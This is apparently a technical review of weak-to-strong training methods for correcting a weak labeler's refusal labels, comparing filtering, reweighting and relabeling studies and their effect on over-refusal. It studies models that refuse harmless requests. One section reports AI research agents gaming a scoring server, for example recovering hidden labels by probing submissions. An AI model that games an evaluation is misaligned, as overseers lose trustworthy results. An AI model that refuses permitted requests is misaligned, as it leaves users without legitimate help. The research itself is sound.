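*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to determine when to replace the weak label with the strong model's own answer. To build it, the researchers had the strong model, Qwen-14B, answer school science questions from ARC, a dataset with known answers. They marked each question "I know" if the model answered correctly and "I don't know" if it didn't, then fine-tuned the model to predict the mark from the question alone.

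The prediction is a probability called P(IK), for "I know". One of the test tasks asks whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. P(IK) was 99.6% when the question asked which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated and the proposed answer was "cancer". It was 12.7% when the question asked what the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles are called and the proposed answer was "respiratory sacs".

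When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after an adjustment called *graph smoothing*, which moves each label slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 · (weak label) + 0.1 · Σⱼ aⱼ · (label of question *j*)

The weights *aⱼ* sum to 1 and are larger for questions that the strong model represents similarly. Some of these questions already have the strong model's answers as labels, so smoothing moves the labels of questions it is less confident about toward those answers. But the effect is small, since a weak label of 1 can't fall below 0.9. Smoothing can therefore flip an uncertain label, but not a confident wrong one.

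The main alternative that the paper tests is the *auxiliary confidence loss* of Burns and colleagues, which needs no classifier. Its training target is a weighted average:

target = (1 − α) · w + α · s

Here *w* is the weak labeler's probability for a class, *s* is the student's probability for that class, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the weak labeler gives "refuse" a probability of 0.8 for the question about killing the lights. If the student gives it 0.3, then *s* is 0 and the target is 0.4, so the student learns to lean towards answering. If the student has already learned the mistake and gives "refuse" 0.6, then *s* is 1 and the target is 0.9, so the loss reinforces the mistake.

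The table shows accuracy in percent on three sets of questions, with two different weak labelers. The student is Qwen-14B throughout.

| Weak labeler and task | Weak labeler | Student, all weak labels | Student, auxiliary loss | Student, selective method | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
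| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best in all six cases, although on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the weak labeler, it fell 21 points short of training on true labels. The auxiliary loss was less reliable, and in that same setting it produced a student that did worse than GPT-2 itself. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, the simpler combination that Burns and colleagues had tried, did even worse, at 61.0%.

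A likely reason is that the auxiliary loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether right or wrong. Ordinary training on GPT-2's labels produced a student that was right 77.9% of the time on SciQ but only 65.9% of the time on BoolQ, so more of the predictions being reinforced on BoolQ were wrong. With the better labels from Qwen-1.8B, the auxiliary loss helped on BoolQ too.

Selecting labels may account for only part of the selective method's gain. Training the classifier requires correct answers from ARC, and the student shares most of its parameters with the classifier. In one variant, the student trained on the ARC data as a second task but kept all its weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the weak labeler, this alone produced 1.9 of the 2.5 points gained on SciQ, 1.7 of 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of 2.5 on CosmosQA. A developer with some correctly labeled requests might therefore get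 much of the benefit by training on them, without selecting among the weak labels.

The classifier also works less well on unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, it separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

For refusals, the developer would train the classifier on requests with trusted harm labels. If these included harmless requests with alarming words, the classifier could learn that the strong model misjudges such requests even when it is confident. But the method would then use the weak label, which for these requests is often a mistaken refusal, so a person would have to review them instead.

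### Combining both models' judgments

The largest search for better methods is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Wen and colleagues published at Anthropic in April 2026. Their weak labeler was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer.

The best method that the researchers tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, while the AI agents' best method reached 0.97. The hand-tuned methods included training only on the weak labeler's more confident labels. The nine agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each started from a different broad research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents couldn't see the true labels. They sent predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned the PGR. The search took five days and cost about $18,000 in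 computing.

Five of the agents' methods show different ways of deciding how far to trust a weak label.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe agreement with evolution strategy | Samples an example more often if a probe of the strong model agrees with its label | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Replaces each label with a probability that combines both models' judgments | 0.78 |
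| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's embeddings | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains first on the weak labeler's most confident half, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Has copies of the student relabel examples they haven't trained on, then softens the labels that are hard to learn | 0.62 |

The method that scored 0.93 begins with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives consistent probabilities across the two. For example, if the probability that reply A is better is 0.8 in one order, the probability that B is better should be 0.2 in the other. Consistency doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

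Each example then gets a weight that depends on whether the probe agrees with the weak label:

- if they agree, w = max(probe's confidence, weak labeler's confidence)
- if they disagree, w = ε · min(probe's confidence, weak labeler's confidence)

where ε is a small number. Suppose the weak labeler's confidence is 0.9, the probe's is 0.7 and ε is 0.05. The example gets a weight of 0.9 if the two agree and 0.035 if they disagree, so it almost disappears from the training data.

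This rule would give a mistaken refusal a high weight if both models reacted to the word "kill", because the weight comes from whichever model is more confident.

The score of 0.93 comes from a longer procedure, and how much the weighting contributed is unknown. After one pass over the reweighted data, an *evolution strategy* tries random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the order of the replies is swapped. The method then combines 16 students trained from different random seeds.

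The consistency check would also be weaker for refusal labels. When a model compares two replies, swapping them reverses the right answer, so a model that always prefers the first reply fails the check. For refusal labels, a developer could pair "this request is harmful" with "this request is harmless", but a model that calls every request harmless would pass.

The posterior method, which scored 0.78, applies Bayes' rule as in the running example, but lets the weak labeler's error rates vary from one example to the next. In terms of refusals, it models the chance that the weak labeler refuses a request *x* as

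P(refusal | x) = t(x) · p(x) + f(x) · (1 − p(x))

where *p(x)* is the strong model's probability that the request is harmful, *t(x)* is the rate at which the weak labeler refuses harmful requests like this one, and *f(x)* is the rate at which it refuses harmless ones. Both rates depend on four features, namely the weak labeler's confidence, the strong model's average judgment over several prompts, how much that judgment varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree. The method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely, so it needs no true labels.

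This method suits a labeler that reacts to alarming words, but only if the strong model doesn't react to them too. It infers a high *f(x)* from refusals of requests with a low *p(x)*, so it can't detect mistakes on requests where *p(x)* is also high. It also runs two rounds of training a student on the new labels and re-estimating the error rates from the student's predictions, which risks counting the same weak labels more than once.

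Overlap density, at 0.75, uses the strong model's embedding of each example (a list of numbers taken from one layer) rather than its judgment. The method favours labels that a simple classifier can predict from the embeddings and that nearby examples share. It also favours examples in well-populated regions and those on which the weak labeler is moderately confident. This should remove scattered mistakes, such as a wrongly refused request surrounded by "comply" labels. But it may keep consistent mistakes, because refusals triggered by the same word can lie close together and share a label with their neighbours.

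### How well the scores carry over

The agents' scores are probably too high, because some of the gains came from exploiting the test. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, so the agents could repeatedly use the test score to choose between methods. The researchers acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the student that scored best, and used it to train the next one. Agents also recovered true labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

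The mathematics and coding tasks were even easier to exploit. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well by choosing it, without using the weak labels. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues therefore used these tasks only to test whether methods found on the preference data also worked elsewhere. They allowed only a method's settings to change.

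The agents' best method passed this test on both tasks, but another leading method worked on mathematics and failed on code. That second method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. A refusal filter could fail in the same way if the strong model judges harm well in some categories and badly in others, so an average over all categories would be a poor test.

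The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem, and its half-point gain was within the noise. The researchers applied the posterior method to preferences about helpfulness, but the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They measured these preferences by having the model choose between the single tokens "A" and "B", much as a developer might ask whether a request is harmful. They suspect that this format caused the weak preferences, rather than a lack of knowledge in the model, but they hadn't yet tried letting the model reason before it chose.

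### Signals from the weak labeler alone

A filter can also look for signs that the weak labeler is unsure. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the weak labeler each question several times, with the answer options in a different order or the question in different words. They then measured how much its answers varied by their entropy:

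S = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where *pₖ* is the share of the attempts that gave answer *k*. If the weak labeler refuses a request five times out of five, the entropy is 0. If it refuses three times out of five, the entropy is 0.67. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. They also tried keeping every question and giving more weight to answers that the weak labeler repeated more often.

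The task closest to judging harm in these experiments was classifying the narrator's behaviour in short stories as morally acceptable or not. The weak labeler, Llama 2 7B, labeled 79.0% of the stories correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 60.5% after training on all of those labels and 80.9% after training on the filtered set.

The 20-point gain makes filtering look better than it is because the baseline was unusually weak. Students trained on all the labels did far worse than their teachers on this dataset with every pair of models, so something beyond ordinary label errors seems to have gone wrong. The filtered student was only two points better than its teacher. Filtering beat weighting on this dataset for three of the four pairs, but it didn't always help on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered the accuracy of a Mistral 7B student from 50.9% to 45.8%. The loss disappeared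 when Guo and Yang reduced the filtered data to the size of the original dataset.

Filtering by entropy is bad at removing consistent mistakes. A weak labeler that refuses whenever a prompt contains "kill" will usually refuse the question about killing the lights on every attempt, so the entropy is 0 and the mistake stays in the data.

A weak labeler's activations may contain information that its answers don't. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to predict whether a weak label is correct from the weak labeler's activations at the last token of its answer. The student then trains on the labels that the network scores as most likely to be correct. In the main experiment, the network learned from labeled MMLU questions and then scored the weak labels on five other sets of multiple-choice questions.

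With OLMo2-1B as the weak labeler and OLMo2-13B as the student, average accuracy was 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after filtering and 81.2% with true labels. The student scored 73.8% before training. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is usually measured from the weak labeler's accuracy, here 43.1%, so even the unfiltered student would score 0.83, although it learned very little from the labels. The paper instead measures progress from the untrained student, which gives 12% without the filter and 96% with it. An experiment on refusals would need the same baseline.

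Filtered labels gave a result close to that of true labels, although the difference was still statistically significant. About four fifths of the gain came from one dataset, OpenBookQA, where random weak labels had lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2% and filtered ones raised it to 78.8%. The network also separated correct from incorrect labels perfectly on OpenBookQA, which was supposed to be new to it. It may have trained on some of the same questions, because MMLU's auxiliary training set draws on older datasets, including OpenBookQA and ARC. Its AUC was lower on SciQ (0.78) and SocialIQA (0.69).

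Gains were smaller elsewhere. Qwen3-14B improved from 86.0% with random weak labels to 87.1% with filtered ones. On finding the best move in chess, filtering raised OLMo2-13B's score from 38.3% to 41.5%, but true labels raised it to 54.5%.

The network needs thousands of labeled examples that resemble the target task. After training on multiple-choice questions, it scored other multiple-choice questions with an average AUC of 0.92. After training on chess, it had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. A developer who wanted to use this method on refusals would probably need correct labels for refusals, not just for another task with plentiful labels.

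The main experiments also used true labels to decide how many weak labels to keep. *Trust Functions* offers a more practical alternative, in which a developer checks a sample of labels by hand and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps an upper bound on the share of wrong labels below a target:

upper bound = r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here *r* is the share of wrong labels among the *n* checked labels above the threshold, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. If 20 of 200 checked refusals are wrong and *δ* is 0.1, the bound is 0.10 + 0.076, or about 18%.

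In chess, a threshold chosen from 3,000 checked labels kept 16.1% of the data, with fewer than 10% of the kept labels wrong. But the guarantee on that error rate holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance, and when the researchers corrected for having tried many thresholds, none met the 10% target. A valid bound on the error rate also doesn't limit how many correct labels the filter discards.

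### Filters discard the hard questions

A filter that keeps the most reliable labels tends to keep the easiest questions, because weak labelers make most of their mistakes on hard ones. From a set of competition math problems, the filter in *Trust Functions* kept 239 of the 335 easiest and 14 of the 890 hardest. Many labels on the hard problems were wrong, so a good filter should remove them, but removing them leaves the student with few examples of the problems where it most needs to improve.

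In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied this loss directly. Their weak labeler answered each mathematics problem ten times. They used its most common answer as the label and kept the problem only if enough of the ten answers agreed. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and a 7B DeepSeek model supervised a 67B one. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

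| Agreement required | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 22.6 | not tested |

Requiring more agreement made the labels more accurate, yet both students eventually got worse. At the strictest setting, the Llama student scored below its weak labeler, which scored 23.8%. The average difficulty of the remaining problems had fallen from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The filter had also changed the mix of topics, reducing the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%.

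Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of difficult and varied problems. Stricter filters also left fewer examples, which may explain some of the decline. The best threshold differed between the two pairs of models. Requiring 70% agreement gave the Llama student its best result but left the DeepSeek student slightly worse than with no filter. A developer can't choose the threshold by label accuracy alone, and would need to test the student at several thresholds on a trusted test set.

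Their remedy is a second stage that reuses the discarded problems. The student from the first stage answers each one several times, and the problems on which its answers mostly agree return to the training data, labeled with those answers. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the combined set. The best result for Llama rose from 34.4% to 35.2% on MATH and from 80.3% to 81.5% on GSM8K.

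The evidence for this stage is much stronger on GSM8K than on MATH. All 16 combinations of thresholds improved on the first stage for Llama on GSM8K, but only 4 of 15 did on MATH. The improvement from 34.4% to 35.2% is four problems out of 500, and it is the best result from many settings. The second filter also seems necessary. When Shi and colleagues added back all the discarded GSM8K problems with the student's answers, accuracy fell in three of four cases and stayed the same in the fourth.

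Borderline requests are the closest equivalent of hard problems in refusal data, but the second stage may help less with them. Shi and colleagues discarded problems because the weak labeler was unsure, so the student's answers added new evidence. A refusal filter discards a label because the strong model judged the request harmless, and the trained student will often repeat that judgment and label the request "comply". Putting these requests back into the training data would then amount to relabeling every discarded refusal, including the correct ones.

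## Does correcting refusal labels make the student less over-cautious?

No published study appears to have tested this directly on a chat model, and the nearest work trains classifiers on corrected labels. *Protect* (2025) used a teacher model to reason about each item in its safety data and propose a new label, and the researchers checked samples of the changes by hand. *Protect* trains a guardrail, which passes or fails text and doesn't answer requests, so it can't show whether correcting labels would make a chat model less cautious.

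Correcting labels can remove only the over-refusal that wrong labels cause, so the benefit depends on how many labels are wrong and how much over-refusal a student would still learn from correct ones.

### How many harm labels are wrong

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for wrong harm labels in 11 datasets that they built from public sources, seven of online comments and four of conversations with chatbots. They flagged a label as suspicious if the texts with the most similar embeddings mostly had the opposite label. The method flagged 2.2% to 15.1% of the labels in each dataset, and 6.16% on average.

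The two highest figures, 15.1% and 12.4%, come from Anthropic's conversation data and partly result from how Zhu and colleagues converted it. In one dataset, people had only said which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues labeled that one harmless and the other harmful, although both could be harmful. Without these two datasets, the average is about 4.5%.

For over-refusal, the direction of the label errors matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues estimated this direction without true labels, from how often similar texts had the same label. The table gives some of their estimates in percent.

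| Dataset | Harmless texts labeled harmful | Harmful texts labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 29.7 | 22.7 |

The BeaverTails estimates are close to the weak labeler's 15% and 10% error rates in the running example. But these labels describe comments and conversations, not whether a request should be refused, and a harmless reply to a harmful request can count as safe.

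The estimates also look unreliable. If 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones were labeled toxic, then at least 29.7% of all comments would carry that label, whatever the true mix, but only about 14% do. The method also assumes that similar texts have the same true label. If a harmless request resembles harmful ones, the method may flag its correct label and so create a new false refusal.

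Human annotators rechecked 1,000 flagged comments from the toxicity dataset and agreed that 415 of the labels were wrong. They accepted 73 of the 97 proposed changes from toxic to non-toxic, but only 342 of the 903 from non-toxic to toxic. A filter for false refusals makes the first kind of change, which the annotators accepted more often, although 97 is a small sample.

The annotators also rejected 189 of 1,000 labels that the method had not flagged. Zhu and colleagues report that the method found 69% of the errors, but that figure gives the flagged and unflagged samples equal weight, although unflagged comments make up about 95% of the dataset. Weighting the samples by their real shares gives a detection rate of about 10% and implies that the annotators would reject roughly a fifth of all the labels. Many of these rejections probably reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic. A developer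 measuring errors in refusal labels would have the same problem, because the error rate depends on whose policy defines an error.

Correcting the flagged labels produced better classifiers. On the 2,000 rechecked comments, the F1 score rose from 47.3% to 53.9% for a BERT classifier and from 41.3% to 55.2% for a GPT-2 classifier. The method had flagged half of those comments, so flagged comments make up a far larger share of this test than of the full dataset.

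### Correct refusals can cause over-refusal

A student can become over-cautious even if every refusal in its training data is warranted. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. The toxic training prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, so some may have been harmless.

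The paper's explanation doesn't depend on wrong labels, though. When a model trains on a refusal of one request, *x*, its probability of refusing another request, *x′*, changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

*K* compares gradients. It is large when the parameter changes that affect the model's output on *x* also affect its output on *x′*. Suppose *x* is "How do I kill a person?", and *K* is 0.8 for the question about killing the lights and 0.1 for a question about hurricanes. Each training step on *x* then pushes the model eight times as hard towards refusing the question about the lights as towards refusing the one about hurricanes. This happens even if the question about the lights has no wrong label or isn't in the training data at all.

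The researchers measured *K* on 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked toxic, and 25 ordinary ones. *K* stayed high between the toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training, so refusal training wasn't teaching the model to separate them. To fix this, the researchers add a stage before safety training that pushes the two kinds of prompt apart in the model's activations. This stage uses the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which is also one of the test sets, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that the method works on new prompts.

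A student may also learn little about harm from correct labels if the words alone predict them, as in many of the public datasets Wu and Wei examined.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested how much training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse similar harmless ones. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals mostly removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all of them.

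When harmless examples with answers received 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the harmless requests rewritten from harmful ones. When the rewrites were less like the originals, it refused 45%, compared with only 2% of those same requests before training. The drop from 71% to 45% fits the explanation that the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

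### The wording of a correct refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests the same and changed only the refusals in the training data. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. Most refusals in the original safety data begin with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim had Llama-3.3-70B remove or move the statement, or make the reason more specific. The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts, then of harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts, that two of the resulting models answered.

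| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 / 2 | 49 / 0 |
| Statement only | 48 / 2 | 56 / 1 |
| Reason, then statement | 60 / 4 | 60 / 2 |
| Reason only | 71 / 6 | 75 / 6 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 / 5 | 83 / 8 |

Rewriting the refusals roughly doubled the share of safe prompts that Llama answered, from 39% to 80%. This is probably because an explanation of why counterfeiting money is illegal makes sense only after a request about counterfeiting, while a stock apology fits any request. A label filter would treat every row of the table alike, because the refused requests are the same in each.

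The models trained only on reasons also answered a few more malicious prompts, up to eight more in every hundred for Mistral. But on four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, their average rate of harmful compliance was about the same as that of models trained on both statements and reasons (20% against 21% for Llama, and 15% against 16% for Mistral). Kim and Kim counted partial and evasive replies to safe prompts as failures to answer, so Llama's worst-case failure rate of 61% includes some replies that weren't outright refusals.

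If a developer trains on refusals written by the weak labeler, even the correct ones may be worth rewriting. The strong model could rewrite them while judging them.

### How much a perfect filter could remove

In the running example, a perfect filter discards all 1,200 false refusals. The student then trains on 8,800 examples, and 1,800 of them (about 20%) are correct refusals. Kim and Kim's training data had a similar share of safety examples, 256 out of 1,280. The Llama model trained on that data with the usual kind of refusal answered only 39% of safe XSTest prompts. Perfectly filtered data could still produce a very cautious student.

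The student in the running example would probably do better than that, because its data include 240 harmless requests with alarming words that the weak labeler correctly marked "comply", whereas Kim and Kim drew their harmless examples from Alpaca's general instructions. But the filter doesn't prevent the remaining over-refusal, because it removes wrong labels without making harmful and harmless requests any less similar.

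A developer can measure this limit by training one copy of the student on the weak labels and another on trusted labels. Suppose the first refuses 40% of harmless requests with alarming words and the second refuses 30%. Fixing every label would then lower the refusal rate on these requests by ten points. A filter that lowered it by more than that would probably be doing so by discarding correct refusals.

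### Adding answers to alarming requests

The alternative is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with proper answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does this with 248 matched examples. The table shows results, in percent, for the version of Llama 3 described above.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and about 22,000 Alpaca examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
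|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Alarming but harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples did far better than the general ones, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has a fault that ordinary safety training doesn't cause, so almost any change might have helped. The refusal rate on harmless requests was also higher after training than before on all five benchmarks, which contradicts the paper's claim that its method reduced refusals to below their original level.

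Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, offer a better controlled comparison. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 replies to each from the model they wanted to train. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. A prompt was eligible if some of its replies were harmful and some weren't, and its score was

harmful rate = harmful replies / 64

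They trained the model on the highest-scoring half of the eligible prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe replies. In other runs, they alternated these examples with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, each with an answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Training data | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded |
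|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts | 32.4 | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 83.8 | 32.0 | 2.1 |
| Hardest harmful prompts, with answers to harmless ones | 49.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Random harmful prompts, with answers to harmless ones | 30.0 | 16.7 | 7.9 |

Training on safe replies to harmful prompts nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless prompts in the same style. Training on plain harmless prompts raised them by only ten points, so fine-tuning in general doesn't account for most of the increase. Adding answers reversed more than half of the increase but raised successful jailbreaks by three points. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, refusals rose from 14.3% to 90.0%, and adding answers lowered them only to 66.2%.

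These results also suggest that relabeling false refusals is better than discarding them, because relabeling adds "comply" labels. In the running example, if a perfect filter relabels the false refusals, the requests with alarming words end up with 900 refusals and 900 "comply" labels, the same one-to-one mix that Gupta and colleagues used. Discarding the false refusals leaves 900 refusals and 340 "comply" labels, a ratio that Gupta and colleagues never tested.

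They also found an easy way to get the new replies needed to relabel written refusals. For each harmless prompt, they sampled four replies from the model and kept one that a classifier didn't count as a refusal. This worked for 91% of the prompts with Llama 3 8B. The method fails on prompts that the model refuses all four times, which are the ones where it most needs an example of an answer. For those, a developer would have to sample more replies or get an answer from a person or another model.

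In the last two rows of the table, choosing random harmful prompts instead of the hardest ones lowered refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts from 49.0% to 30.0%, but more harmful jailbreaks succeeded, so it's hard to say which model is better. A label filter could also reduce over-refusal and increase harmful compliance simply by making the student refuse less often. A fair comparison would be between students with the same rate of harmful compliance, which a developer could arrange by varying the number of refusals in the training data.

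### A teacher that refused almost everything

One experiment seems to show that a student can avoid becoming over-cautious even when its teacher is extremely over-cautious. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that refused 96% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions, including a question about who Larry Page is. After training, the student models refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the same instructions.

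The teacher was a copy of the student with one modification. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction, *d*, and added it to the model's activations at one layer, for every token:

h* = h + d

This made the copy refuse regardless of the request. They then gave the student 100 harmful prompts and had it write eight replies to each. At every token of a reply, they compared the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to 50 "safety tokens", and trained the student to reduce

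L = Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where the sum runs over those 50 tokens. To find them, they looked for tokens that the teacher made much more likely than the original model did. These included "Sorry" and "illegal". The loss ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which limits how far the training can disturb the model's other abilities.

The student didn't inherit the over-refusal, probably mainly because it never trained on the teacher's refusals of harmless requests. Every training prompt came from the unsafe part of PKU-SafeRLHF, so the dataset's labels had already determined which requests the student should learn to refuse. A weak labeler's own choices of which requests to refuse are sometimes wrong. SafeSteer therefore shows what can happen after nearly perfect filtering.

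This is still mildly encouraging because it suggests the student needn't learn the weak labeler's general caution from its correct refusals. But Li and colleagues tested over-refusal only on AlpacaEval, which consists of ordinary instructions. Gupta and colleagues found that over-refusal increased much more on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks than on plain ones, so AlpacaEval could miss most of the problem.

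Some of the models also learned few new refusals that could spread to harmless instructions. For Llama 3 8B, the average rate of harmful replies fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, and refusals of harmless instructions fell slightly too. The two Qwen models changed more. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful replies fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and refusals of harmless instructions rose from 1.4% to 2.7%. In Qwen3-4B, harmful replies fell from 2.87% to 0.91%, and refusals of harmless instructions rose from 2.2% to 4.0%. The numbers are small, and Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but the increases are in the direction the similarity explanation predicts.

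### Choosing refusals with a probe

A developer could also use the student's internal signals to choose which refusals to train on, instead of which to correct. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, did this for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models with poor safety training, the probe's refusal score rose on harmful requests and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff.

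Their selection rule measures the size of the drop for each training example:

misalignment score = I − I′

where *I* is the refusal score on the plateau and *I′* is the score at the end of the reasoning. From 40,000 safety examples, they kept the 700 with the largest drops. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with JailbreakBench first and WildJailbreak second.

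| Training data | 8B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 19.0 | 31.2 / 38.0 |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0 / 6.5 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement with less than 2% of the data. It also preserved slightly more accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than training on all the data did (41.7% against 40.7% for the 8B model). But the comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. Kim and Kim needed only 256 safety examples to get base models to refuse nearly all openly harmful requests, so a random selection might have worked almost as well.

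Yin and colleagues were trying to make models refuse more, and their main results don't cover over-refusal. Their rule would have mixed effects if applied to a weak labeler's refusals. The scores below are invented to show four cases.

| Request that the weak labeler refused | *I* | *I′* | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the student leans towards refusing but answers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Correct catch kept |
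| Harmful, and the student never leans towards refusing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Correct catch discarded |
| Harmless, and the student never leans towards refusing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | False refusal discarded |
| Harmless but alarming, and the student leans towards refusing but answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | False refusal kept |

The last case is the most worrying for over-refusal. The word "kill" may raise the refusal score while the student reasons about the lights. If the student then answers anyway, the rule counts the correct answer as a failure and selects the false refusal for training. A harmfulness probe might prevent this, because a model's activations can indicate that a request is harmless even when the model leans towards refusing it. The developer could then keep a refusal only if the harm score is high and the drop is large.

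## Which correct catches are lost, and how can the losses be found?

The sharp filter in the running example discards 180 of the weak labeler's 1,800 correct catches. If the losses are spread evenly across categories of harmful request, the student keeps nine tenths of the refusals in each category and probably still learns to refuse those requests. If 150 of the 180 instead come from one category that began with 200 correct catches, the student has only 50 refusals left in that category, although *b* is still 0.1.

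### Requests that a capable model may wrongly call harmless

Some refusals follow from a company's rules, such as a pharmacy's rule against recommending particular medicines. When a customer asks, "Which allergy tablet is best for me?", a strong model that hasn't been given the rule will probably label the question harmless, and the filter will discard a correct refusal.

Content moderators have the same difficulty. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that one platform may ban content that another permits or even promotes. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a written policy along with the content and decide whether the content breaks it. In their own tests across seven areas of harm, it was at least as accurate as much larger models. A developer could likewise include the refusal policy in the prompt to the strong model. This may not be enough, because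 the verdict can still change with the prompt's wording.

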